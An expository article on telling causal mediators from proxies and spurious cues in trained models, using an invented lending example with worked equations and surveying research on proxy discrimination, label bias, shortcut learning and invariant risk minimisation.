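# Telling Proxy Features from Causal Mediators in What Models Learn

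## Causes, proxies and mediators: the basic ideas

A lender trains a statistical model on its past loans. The records list each borrower's features, such as savings, address and purchases, and whether the borrower defaulted or repaid. The trained model turns a new applicant's features into a risk score. Suppose the lender notices that applicants from poor neighbourhoods get high scores, and wants to know what the model has learned.

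A model that uses neighbourhood to predict loan default may be relying on a cause of default. Jobs may be scarcer and credit more expensive in some neighbourhoods, which makes loans harder to repay. Neighbourhood may instead be a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but does not cause it. It may also pass on the effect of something else. In a segregated city, race affects where people live, and where they live affects whether they can repay. Neighbourhood is then a *mediator*, a variable on a causal path between a cause and an outcome, through which some of the effect passes. A model that gives weight to this mediator can be accurate and still penalise people for the effects of segregation.

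A *proxy* is a feature that a model uses in place of a correlated variable, usually a *protected attribute*, which is a characteristic such as race or sex that is not supposed to be a basis for the decision. The same zip code can be both a proxy and a mediator, because "mediator" describes a variable's place in the world's causal order, while "proxy" describes how a model uses it.

Accuracy alone does not separate these cases. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that prediction models are typically neither meant nor able to distinguish between features that cause the outcome, features that the outcome causes (such as anatomy in a scan that a disease has altered), and features that merely share a cause with it. People who know the domain have to make that judgement, and they need a language for expressing it.

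### Graphs and equations

Causal relations are usually represented with a causal graph, in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second. *Causal Models* (2018), the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a cause can be direct relative to one set of variables but indirect once a variable between it and its effect is added.

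A graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how strongly. Specifying that requires a *structural causal model*, which has one equation per variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and chance. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) treats these equations as assignments, which run in one direction only. An equation for default risk that includes neighbourhood therefore does not imply that lowering someone's risk improves the neighbourhood, even if the equation can be rearranged to put neighbourhood alone on the left.

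The following lending example is invented, and much simpler than any real loan book. Its variables are on arbitrary scales.

| Variable | Meaning | Equation | Variance of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Protected attribute (group) | 0 or 1 with equal chance | – |
| Z | Neighbourhood disadvantage | Z = 2A + noise | 1 |
| S | Savings | S = 8 − A + noise | 0.75 |
| D | Shopping-habits score | D = A + noise | 0.25 |
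| Y | Default risk | Y = 30 + 3Z − 2S + noise | left open |

Every noise term has mean zero and is independent of the others. Drawn as a graph, the system has three branches leaving A:

- A → Z → Y
- A → S → Y
- A → D

Average default risk is 14 in group 0 and 22 in group 1. Of the 8-point gap, 6 points pass through neighbourhood (2 × 3) and 2 through savings (−1 × −2). Multiplying the coefficients along the arrows works here because the system is linear; other systems need more careful formulas. Neighbourhood (Z) and savings (S) both cause default and mediate the effect of A, with Z carrying most of it. D is a spurious cue because group 1 shops somewhat differently, but shopping doesn't affect anything else in these equations.

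### Observing a value and setting it

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, which differs from observing that X has that value. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes the operation as replacing the function that normally produces X with the constant x and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it.

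*Causal Models* illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob and the gas supply determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. With the knob on high, the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone then overrides the usual mechanism and sets the flame to low (the entry suggests using kerosene and a match). The meat comes out rare, but the gas level does not change. Someone who only *observed* a low flame could reasonably guess that the knob was turned down. After the intervention, that guess is no longer reasonable because the flame is no longer evidence about its usual causes.

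The same thing happens with shopping habits. Among the lender's past borrowers, each extra point of D goes with 4 extra points of default risk on the best straight-line fit, because a high D is a sign of group 1, which has more disadvantage and less savings. But setting D does not change the average risk. D does not appear in the equations for Y, Z or S, so the average risk under do(D = d) is 18 for every d.

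A is responsible for the difference. It acts here as a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables move together whether or not one affects the other. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) illustrates this with a job-training scheme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work even if they do not enrol, so simply comparing participants with everyone else overstates the effect of the training.

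Confounding can also distort the size of a real effect. In the lending example, a borrower with one more point of neighbourhood disadvantage has, on average, 3.5 more points of risk, but intervening to add a point of disadvantage would raise risk by only 3 points. The extra half point arises because borrowers with more disadvantage are more likely to be in group 1, which has lower savings and so higher risk.

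The standard fix is to measure the relation separately among people who share each value of the confounder, then average the results over the whole population. Within either group, the slope on Z is exactly 3 and the slope on D is zero. This method requires a record of the confounder, so a lender that has never recorded A must rely on some other evidence or assumption.

The calculations also assume what Wang and colleagues call autonomy, which means that overriding one equation leaves all the others intact. They caution that this assumption can fail in real systems, since a treatment may, for example, change how patients behave. A family that moves to a better district might start to save differently, and the equation for S would then change. A related problem arises when an intervention comes in several versions, and their standard example is obesity. Neighbourhood disadvantage seems to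 have the same problem. A family can leave the neighbourhood, or the city can improve it, and the two might not change the risk of default by the same amount. The invented example uses the single number 3 for every version.

This difficulty is most acute for protected attributes. Kilbertus and colleagues observe that an intervention on race or gender is notoriously hard even to conceptualise, and that no randomised trial could perform one. They therefore distinguish the attribute from things like a name or the language spoken at home, which someone could actually change. The operation do(A = 1) is trivial in the equations above, but it is unclear what it would mean for an actual person, so any claim about "the effect of race" is also somewhat unclear.

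### The world and the model are two causal systems

So far the graph describes how default comes about. The model that computes the score is also a causal system, with its own inputs and output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the two systems by giving every feature two symbols, one for the true property of the person and one for the value that goes into the algorithm. The algorithm's inputs certainly cause its output, because someone built it that way, and this holds whatever the causal relations among the true properties are.

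*Reliance* is how much a model's output changes when a feature is changed and everything else is held fixed. Anyone who can run the model can measure reliance by running it with and without the change.

Two lenders have unlimited data from the invented example, and each fits the straight-line formula that best predicts default. The first has full records, and its formula is 30 + 3Z − 2S. It gives D no weight because shopping habits add nothing to the prediction once neighbourhood and savings are known. The second keeps no addresses, so it has only S and D, and its formula is 38.14 − 2.86S + 2.57D. D now helps predict default because it is a sign of the missing Z.

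| One more point of | Difference in risk between borrowers | Effect on risk of setting it | Effect on score, full records | Effect on score, no addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z (neighbourhood) | +3.5 | +3 | +3 | 0 (not an input) |
| S (savings) | −3.5 | −2 | −2 | −2.86 |
| D (shopping) | +4 | 0 | 0 | +2.57 |

Both models give high scores to people from poor neighbourhoods. In the second, each extra point of disadvantage goes with about 1.4 extra points of score, although that model has never received an address as input. The lender's original observation is therefore consistent with two quite different models.

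An applicant at the average of group 1, with Z = 2, S = 7 and D = 1, has an expected default risk of 22. The lender without addresses computes a score of 20.7, so it refuses this applicant if it refuses everyone above 20. If the applicant then changes supermarkets and brings D down to 0, the score falls to 18.1 and the lender approves the loan, even though the expected risk is still 22.

Observing an input and setting it can give different results inside the model too, and for some years this caused confusion over how to explain a model's output. Janzing and colleagues give a minimal example in which a function returns its first input and ignores its second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal chance. When both are 1, the output is half a point above average. A method that *observes* inputs credits each with a quarter point, since either input reveals the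 other, while a method that *sets* them credits the whole half point to the first input, the only one the function uses.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found something similar with real data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from a US health survey of 25,535 people, leaving body mass index out of the inputs. The observing method still assigned body mass index importance, because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs the model did have, while the setting method assigned it none.

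Janzing and colleagues hold that setting is the correct notion, while Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on whether one wants to be true to the model or true to the data. Janzing and colleagues seem right about what a model relies on, and Chen and colleagues do not really disagree. Their own test on loans supports the same conclusion. Replacing applicants' features with average values lowered the predicted odds of default much faster when the order came from the setting method than when it came from the observing method. But these odds were the model's own output, so the test gives no evidence that anyone would have become more likely to repay. Being true to the data is also different from being true to its causes, since shopping habits in the lending data are informative about default but do not affect it.

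When does reliance match causal effect? Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, start from the familiar case of ice cream sales and drownings. A model trained on the two will predict more drownings when someone raises the sales figure, and banning ice cream would save nobody. They then prove that a model's average reliance on a feature is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that

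- the independences in the data are exactly those that the causal graph implies,
- the model reproduces the probabilities in the data precisely,
- no variable goes unobserved, and
- no feature is itself an effect of the outcome.

The lender with full records may lack A, but it has both direct causes of default, which in this example is enough for its model's reliance on each feature to match that feature's true effect. The lender without addresses is missing a direct cause, so its model gives D a weight that D's true effect does not justify. A lender cannot tell from its model which of these situations it is in.

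Oh and Jin (2026) argue more generally, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it do not establish how the phenomenon works, even if both are perfect. Accuracy compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison tests the structure of the phenomenon. This is consistent with the theorem by Cheng and colleagues, because the theorem's conditions are the sort of premise that Oh and Jin say must come from elsewhere. The condition that nothing relevant is missing from the data, for example, is a claim about the world, so inspecting the model cannot support it.

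*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) considers a bank that tells a rejected applicant that a salary £5,000 higher and two pets would have secured the loan. This is true of who gets loans in the real world, because the bank's model is itself the mechanism that grants them. But buying pets would not change the applicant's chance of repaying. Explanations of the model are therefore reliable about approval but can be badly wrong about default.

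### Three questions about a feature

The lender's puzzle is therefore several puzzles, and it helps to ask them separately:

- Does the model use the feature?
- What does the feature do in the world?
- What follows if decisions act on it?

The lender without addresses can measure how much its model uses shopping habits, since the score changes by 2.57 points for each point of D, but it can't infer from this that shopping habits affect default. What a model uses can differ from what affects the outcome even when the model is flawless. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* describes a hypothetical model that correctly gives a patient a 15% chance of a stroke, based on age, profession, exercise routine and body mass index. The weights on those features are still a poor guide to action, because a patient who takes up exercise will probably change in body mass as well, whereas a measurement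 of reliance changes one input and holds the rest fixed.

Knowing what causes an outcome in the world also does not show what a model uses to predict it. Suppose a housing experiment proved that neighbourhood disadvantage raises default. A regulator still could not infer from this whether a given lender's model uses neighbourhood, since the model built without addresses does not rely on it at all.

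With full records, the two answers agree, and each point of Z adds 3 to both the risk and the score. The equations don't include the lender's decisions, so they cannot show what happens when the lender starts refusing people based on the score. If a refusal pushed applicants into more expensive credit and reduced their savings by one unit, it would add 2 points to their risk. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, draws the same distinction with a parole board. A model's accuracy can be measured by how often the prisoners it marks as safe avoid reconviction. Even a precise measurement of this is not enough to determine how often prisoners would avoid reconviction if the board released all of them, because that depends on an intervention, do(prediction = safe), which replaces the model with a constant.

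Whether it is acceptable to act on a feature also depends partly on values. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a hospital example in which a patient's age affects readmission partly through laboratory results and partly through type of insurance. Both paths are causal, but they treat the path through laboratory results as legitimate and the path through insurance as unfair. They accept that relying on a causal relationship can still be objectionable on ethical or legal grounds. The same objection can be made to using neighbourhood in the lending example, and whether it succeeds is disputed.

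An auditor may also start with the consequences and find, for example, that refusals fall mainly on group 1. That finding alone does not show which lender the auditor is looking at, because both would produce it. With full records, average scores differ between the groups by 8 points, and the gap comes from two real causes of default. Without addresses, they differ by 5.4 points, and nearly half of that gap comes from shopping habits.

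## When a model uses one feature in place of another

The lender that has no addresses adds 2.57 points to an applicant's score for each point of shopping habits, although shopping has no effect on default. Shopping habits seem to be a proxy for group in that model, though writers on discrimination disagree about what makes something a proxy. Tschantz compared their definitions and found that they combine a few relationships among the proxy, the target it stands in for, and the model's output.

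The word "proxy" can describe a correlation in the world, as in "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending," or what a particular model does, as in "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race." Zip code may still be a proxy for race in lending even if a particular lender's model ignores it.

### The elements of proxy discrimination

| Element | With zip code as the proxy and race as the target |
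|---|---|
| Capacity | Zip code can recreate race with some accuracy |
| Use | Zip code helps to determine the score |
| Target unused | Race itself does not help to determine the score |
| Bottom-line impact | Scores are associated with race |
| Consequential use | Scores are associated with race because the model uses zip code |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses zip code because zip code can recreate race |
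| Substitution | The model uses zip code because it does not use race |

Tschantz thinks that nothing should be called a proxy unless it has some capacity, and that proxy discrimination generally also requires use. The other elements strengthen the case but aren't necessary. Most of the elements come in degrees, and he sets no cut-offs.

Impact and consequential use can easily occur separately, since a model might give zip code a small weight while nearly all of the racial gap in its scores comes from income. Capacity-induced use and substitution are harder to separate because they usually occur together. A model without access to race relies on zip code because zip code can recreate race. Tschantz separates them with two examples.

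Suppose the proxy and the target are unrelated to each other, but either one predicts the outcome well enough for the classifier to reach its required accuracy. Suppose also that the proxy costs more to obtain. The classifier will then use the proxy only if the rules forbid using the target. This is substitution without capacity-induced use, because the proxy carries no information about the target.

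Suppose the classifier uses the proxy because the proxy correlates with the target and the target correlates with the outcome. Suppose also that its learning algorithm tends to use every permitted feature that correlates with the outcome, as ridge regression does (a form of linear regression that spreads weight over correlated features). The classifier would then use the proxy whether or not it had the target, so its use of the proxy is capacity-induced but is not substitution. An auditor therefore can't clear a model just by showing that it would still use zip code if it were also given race.

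### Is every correlated feature a proxy?

Some authors call any feature that correlates with a protected attribute a proxy for it. Tschantz's counterexample is a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele, which correlates with race. A model that uses the test to predict sickle cell anaemia has both capacity and use, but the test bears directly on the disease and race has little to do with it. It would be odd to call the test a proxy for race here, and even odder to call the model discriminatory. The definition is also impractical, because almost any two interesting variables correlate a little, and an auditor using it would have to investigate nearly every feature.

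The correlation also doesn't show how the model uses the feature. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that lends in two of four zip codes, one of them predominantly white and the other predominantly black. An applicant's zip code is a good predictor of race, but whether the bank lends in that zip code is not.

In the lending example, correlation with group (A) cannot distinguish neighbourhood disadvantage, the strongest cause of default, from the shopping score, which is a spurious cue. Neighbourhood disadvantage is 2A plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the shopping score is A plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so both have a correlation of 0.71 with group. If the noise has the same shape in both equations, doubling the shopping score gives a variable that is related to A exactly as neighbourhood disadvantage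 is, so no measure of association with group can tell the two apart.

One refinement, which Tschantz takes from Kraemer and colleagues, calls a feature a proxy only if the target is more strongly associated with the outcome than the feature is. As expected, this rule counts shopping as a proxy, because shopping correlates with default less strongly than group does, and excludes neighbourhood, which correlates with default more strongly than group does. But it also counts savings as a proxy, for the same reason as shopping, even though savings are a real cause of default.

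A feature can also reveal a protected attribute without correlating with it. In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine that equal shares of men and women own pets, but that pet ownership correlates with salary among men and not among women. Pet ownership alone gives no information about gender, but pet ownership and salary together give more than salary alone. They propose that a regulator check whether a bank's other inputs reveal anything about a protected attribute beyond what the permitted inputs, such as salary, already reveal. Correlation with the protected attribute is therefore not enough to make a single feature a proxy, nor is it always necessary.

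### What happens when the lender deletes neighbourhood

A lender might delete addresses because zip code is a well-known proxy for race. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that this does little good when the protected trait helps predict the outcome in a way that the remaining data can't capture more directly. A learning algorithm uses whatever correlates with the outcome, so without the obvious proxies it will use less obvious ones.

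In the lending example, we can calculate the effect exactly. With full records, the best straight-line formula is 30 + 3Z − 2S, which gives D no weight.

Without Z, the best formula has to replace 3Z with the best estimate of 3Z from savings and shopping. That means finding the weights a and b for which aS + bD, plus a constant, comes closest to Z. The equations of the example, with a variance of 1/4 for A, give

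- Var(S) = 1/4 + 3/4 = 1
- Var(D) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2
- Cov(S, D) = −1 × 1 × 1/4 = −1/4
- Cov(Z, S) = 2 × −1 × 1/4 = −1/2
- Cov(Z, D) = 2 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/2

For the squared error to be as small as possible, the error must be uncorrelated with both S and D, which gives two conditions:

- a − b/4 = −1/2
- −a/4 + b/2 = 1/2

The solution is a = −2/7 and b = 6/7. Multiplying both by 3 and adding the original −2 to the savings term gives weights of −20/7 (about −2.86) on S and 18/7 (about 2.57) on D.

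On average, group 1 has one point less in savings and one point more in D than group 0. The gap between the average scores is therefore 20/7 + 18/7 = 38/7, or about 5.4 points, compared with 8 before the deletion. Shopping habits account for 18/38 of the new gap, or 47%.

Deleting neighbourhood narrowed the gap and lowered the average score of group 1, but it raised the scores of those members whose neighbourhoods were better than their savings and shopping would suggest. For example, an applicant from group 1 might have savings and shopping habits typical of that group (S = 7, D = 1) but live in a neighbourhood typical of group 0 (Z = 0). The lender with full records correctly computes this applicant's expected risk as 16. The lender without addresses computes 20.7 and refuses the loan if its cut-off is 20.

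Economists call this effect omitted variable bias. When a model lacks a predictive variable, features that correlate with it take over part of its weight. One way to detect proxies is therefore to add the protected attribute to the model and see which weights change. If the lender without addresses adds A to its data, the best formula becomes 30 + 6A − 2S. The weight on D drops to zero, so all of that weight came from D's link with group. The weight on savings returns to −2, so 0.86 of the earlier 2.86 was also proxy weight. Adding A to the model with full records changes nothing.

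The full-records model's treatment of neighbourhood has five of Tschantz's elements: capacity, use, an unused target, impact and consequential use. The other model's treatment of shopping habits has these five plus capacity-induced use and substitution.

### Rival definitions and their verdicts

Prince and Schwarcz build their definition on capacity-induced use. For them, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group is proxy discrimination only if its usefulness derives, at least in part, from that very fact. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, since it would probably stop predicting claims in a model that already included that risk. It is probably not a proxy for race, even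 if African Americans pay more as a result, because it would predict claims equally well in a model that included race. (They assume here that things like income and access to healthcare explain any racial differences in life expectancy.)

A proxy can also be useful because it serves a discriminatory aim. The classic case is redlining, in which banks and insurers refused to serve predominantly African American areas, in many cases because of the residents' race. A model trained only to predict claims or defaults can discriminate in the same way without anyone intending it.

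Datta and colleagues combine capacity with use, and look for both inside the program. They divide a model into an intermediate computation and the rest, and count the intermediate result as a proxy if it predicts the protected attribute and the attribute predicts it. They require both directions because a large enough set of inputs will predict almost any attribute, and a ban on everything that does so would rule out most trained models. For imperfect proxies, they measure the association between an intermediate result P and a protected attribute A as

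1 − [H(P | A) + H(A | P)] / H(P, A)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. They measure influence by giving one person's intermediate value to another at random and recording how often the output changes. A model exhibits *proxy use* if some intermediate result exceeds chosen thresholds on both measures.

This approach catches a case that comparing outcomes would miss. A bank could approve applicants from white zip codes and hide the pattern by also approving people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably turn one down. Approval would no longer be associated with race, but the program would still compute a stand-in for race and act on it. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can satisfy four properties that seem natural, so their verdict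 depends on how the program is written. Two programs that always make the same decisions can therefore receive different verdicts. They leave people to judge separately whether a given use of a proxy is acceptable.

Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy using the causal graph, as a descendant of the protected attribute that someone has chosen to label as a proxy. A model discriminates by a proxy if setting the proxy changes the distribution of predictions. Chockler and Halpern object that proxies need not be descendants. For example, the religion of a person's parents is a good proxy for that person's own religion, but is a cause of it. The objection seems right if a proxy is anything that can stand in for the attribute. But Kilbertus and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a variable through which the attribute's influence passes and on which an intervention makes sense.

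| Definition | Neighbourhood in the model with full records | Shopping in the model without addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Proxy use, if association and influence exceed the thresholds | Proxy use, on the same condition |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Proxy discrimination, if someone labels neighbourhood a proxy | Proxy discrimination, if someone labels shopping a proxy |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Not proxy discrimination | Proxy discrimination |

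The model with full records can therefore meet two of these definitions but not the third. The definitions can also conflict in the other direction. Most carriers of a BRCA variant do not belong to the Facebook group, so the two-way association is probably weak, and the insurer might meet Prince and Schwarcz's definition but not that of Datta and colleagues.

Prince and Schwarcz's definition comes closest to the ordinary idea of using one thing in place of another, since it distinguishes between the two lenders. But testing for it requires a record of the protected attribute, and the test can fail when two features are equally informative. Tschantz gives an example in which two features both equal the outcome. Ridge regression gives each feature a weight of 0.5 when it has both, and a weight of 1 when it has only one. Whichever feature the auditor starts with will therefore look like a proxy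 for the other, and only domain knowledge can settle which one is the proxy.

### Measuring and reducing proxy capacity

Lenders often screen features for proxies before they train a model, usually by combining human review with a measure of correlation. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, points out that these measures average over everyone, so they can miss a feature that reveals group membership for only a few people. The paper's alternative test divides a feature's values into regions, finds the region with the highest share of group members, and flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold.

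A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally. If it were 95%, a region would have to be 19 times as common among members as among non-members when the group is half the population, but about 614 times as common when the group is 3%. Sharma instead fixes this ratio, called the Bayes factor B, and calculates the threshold for a group with population share π as

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

In synthetic data, the test detected a jump in group membership that did not show up in the averages. The jump occurred within a narrow range of one feature's values. As Sharma strengthened it, the highest share rose from 0.30 to 0.91, while the correlation between feature and group stayed at about 0.02.

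Sharma also proposes an alternative to deleting flagged features. A second model computes a correction to the flagged feature from the applicant's unflagged features, and developers train this model to lower the highest share while keeping the correction small. They need group data for this training but not when scoring applicants. For strongly predictive synthetic features that the test had flagged, the corrected versions all passed the test and kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost.

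The demonstration on real data used 2018 census records from California and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The test flagged educational attainment as a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", because that group was concentrated among people without a high-school diploma. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusting the feature with a neural-network correction instead, at three settings, kept between 51% and 89% of that difference. It kept 89% at the setting that reduced capacity least, where the highest share fell from 0.29 to 0.24, and 51% at the setting that reduced it most, where the highest share fell to 0.14.

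This is fairly weak evidence about serious proxies. Education barely met the threshold, and only because Sharma set B at 3. With B at 19, as in the synthetic experiments, the threshold would have been about 72%, far above the observed share.

Because the test examines features one at a time, it also cannot detect pairs like pet ownership and salary. Lenders rarely record race and often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Sharma notes that the correction for errors in those estimates fails when the feature being tested is zip code. It is unsettled whether the law permits the adjustment. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has patents pending on the methods.

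The test doesn't use the outcome, by design, so a lender can apply the same standard to every model it builds. But this also means the test can't distinguish a cause from a cue. If the noise in the lending example is bell-shaped, group 1 makes up about 99% of the tenth of borrowers with the most neighbourhood disadvantage, and about 99% of the tenth with the highest shopping scores. With B = 19 the threshold is 95%, so the test flags both features. It doesn't flag savings, because group 1 makes up only about 90% of the tenth with the least savings.

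### When the label is the proxy

All of these definitions concern a model's inputs, where a proxy feature stands in for an attribute that the model is not supposed to use. The *label*, the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict, can also be a proxy. A proxy label stands in for the outcome that the model's users care about. For example, parole boards want to know who will reoffend, but they have records only of who was reconvicted.

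In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for consideration. The researchers had the scores, the underlying data and later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

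At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This happened because the algorithm predicted healthcare costs, and unequal access to care led the health system to spend less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses but cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

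Cost seemed a reasonable substitute for health because sicker patients generally cost more, and by some measures of accuracy it worked well. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health. Checking the scores against costs could not have exposed it.

A proxy label can also create proxy features. Suppose the lender with full records counts an account as a default whenever its staff send it to debt collectors, and they do this more readily for group 1. As a result, recorded risk is 2 points too high for every member of that group. The best formula for the recorded label is then 31.9 + 3.3Z − 2.2S + 0.6D. Shopping habits now get a weight in the formula, even though no cause of default is missing from the data, because they help predict how staff will treat the borrower. The groups' average scores differ by 9.4 points, while their true average risks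 differ by 8. Adding more features that reveal group membership would push the gap in scores towards 10, the gap in the recorded label.

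## Telling a spurious cue from a cause

Both of the lender's flawed models, the one without addresses and the one trained on biased default records, give weight to shopping habits, which do not cause default. Neither model has failed by the standard of its training, because ordinary training minimises the average error on past data, and a cue that lowers this error is as good as a cause that lowers it by the same amount.

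Suppose shopping habits tracked neighbourhood perfectly, so that Z = 2D for every past borrower. The terms 3Z, 6D and 1.5Z + 3D would then be equal for each borrower, and formulas that differed only in which of these terms they used would make identical errors. More loans of the same kind would not help distinguish the formulas, so the choice between them would depend on some detail of the learning algorithm.

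A cue can also predict better than the cause does. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂, of the outcome Y:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best linear predictor of Y gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, these are 0.09 and 0.91, so X₂ gets nearly all the weight even though it has no effect on Y.

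Cues are also often easier to learn. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the classifier can do well by checking the colour of the landscape, but then fails on a cow on a beach. Relying on such a cue is called *shortcut learning*, and a few beach cows in the training data may not prevent it. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) proposes that models quickly learn a simple pattern that fits most examples and then memorise the exceptions. Such a model would make no errors on its training data but would still misclassify a new photograph of a cow on a beach.

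Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random before training. These examples contain the same pastures and deserts, so a high score is no evidence that the model recognises cows. Random shuffling also destroys useful information. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, came from different writers under different conditions, and shuffling them hid which patterns held for every writer.

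### Three tests

One test is to change the cue alone, both in the model's input, to see whether the prediction changes, and in the world, to see whether the outcome does. The model relies on a spurious cue if its prediction changes but the outcome does not. A number in a table, such as a measure of shopping habits, is easy to change by itself, but it is hard to make a text longer without also making it clearer or duller.

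Another test is to break the correlation between the cue and the outcome in the test data. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) applies this to models that are given an image and judge which of two answers about it is better. The more informative answer was wrong in only 32% of the original pairs, and the judges scored above 65%. After the researchers removed pairs until this share reached 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Much of the earlier score had come from preferring informative answers. But breaking the correlation between a real cause and the outcome would also lower a good model's accuracy, so this test only works if someone has already decided which feature is the cue.

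The third test compares *environments*, which are sets of data on the same variables from different places, periods or experimental conditions. If 80% of the cows in one country are in pastures, compared with 90% in another, the link between cows and grass is unstable. Unlike the other two, this test does not require anyone to suspect a particular cue beforehand.

### The invariance principle

The comparison relies on a principle that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned into a statistical method. The relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same across environments, provided that the environments do not interfere with the outcome's own equation. In symbols, every environment e satisfies

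Yᵉ = g(direct causesᵉ, noiseᵉ)

with the same function g and the same distribution of noise, which is independent of the direct causes. The causes themselves may be distributed quite differently from one environment to the next.

Suppose the lender opens a branch in a less segregated city, where Z = A + noise instead of 2A + noise, and everything else stays the same. The best straight-line formulas in the two cities have these weights:

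| Features in the formula | First city | Less segregated city |
|---|---|---|
| Z and S | 3 and −2 | 3 and −2 |
| S and D | −2.86 and 2.57 | −2.43 and 1.29 |
| Z alone | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| A alone | 8 | 5 |

Only the formula with both direct causes is stable. Neighbourhood (Z) is a real cause, but it fails on its own because its weight also reflects the omitted savings. Group (A) fails because it is an indirect cause and one of the links it works through has weakened.

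Peters and colleagues test every possible set of features in this way, keep the sets whose relation to the outcome appears stable, and report only the features that all of these sets share. In the example, a lender that records Z, S and D would keep {Z, S} and {Z, S, D}, so the method correctly reports Z and S. If each test has a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% probability that all the reported features are causes.

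That guarantee is one-sided, since the method may miss some causes or report none. With a single environment it always reports none (apart from statistical error), because the empty set of features is trivially stable. It also reports none if the second city differs only in how group 1 shops. Comparing the cities then shows that shopping habits are an unstable predictor of default, but not that neighbourhood or savings cause it. Adding environments can only increase the number of causes the method can identify.

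The basic version of the method makes three demands of the data:

- The recorded features include all the direct causes of the outcome.
- No environment changes the outcome's own equation.
- No unrecorded variable affects both the outcome and its direct causes.

If the second city had stricter rules on debt collection, for example, the equation for default might change, and the true causes would fail the test too. A lender with data from only one city could also split its borrowers by something that comes before default, such as the year of the application. But splitting them by something that default affects, such as later contact with debt collectors, could destroy the stability that the method relies on.

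### Invariant risk minimisation on coloured digits

Testing sets of features is impractical for images, since the number of sets grows exponentially and a single pixel is hardly a cause of anything. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which learns the features and looks for stability at the same time. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Training minimises the total error over the environments,

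Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to the condition that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment separately. Solving this exactly is very difficult, so their practical version replaces the condition with a penalty. It multiplies the model's output by a dummy number, fixed at 1, and measures how quickly the error in each environment would change if that number moved. The penalty is zero when no environment would benefit from a small increase or decrease in the model's confidence.

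They tested this on MNIST digits. They labelled digits 0–4 as 0 and digits 5–9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green to match its label, except in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicted the label better than shape did in training, but was badly misleading in the test. A model that uses colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% in the second, so no single level of confidence suits both, and the penalty detects this.

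| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM achieved most of the accuracy of a model that never saw colour. But a developer who compared the models only on data like the training data would have chosen the one that scored 17.1%.

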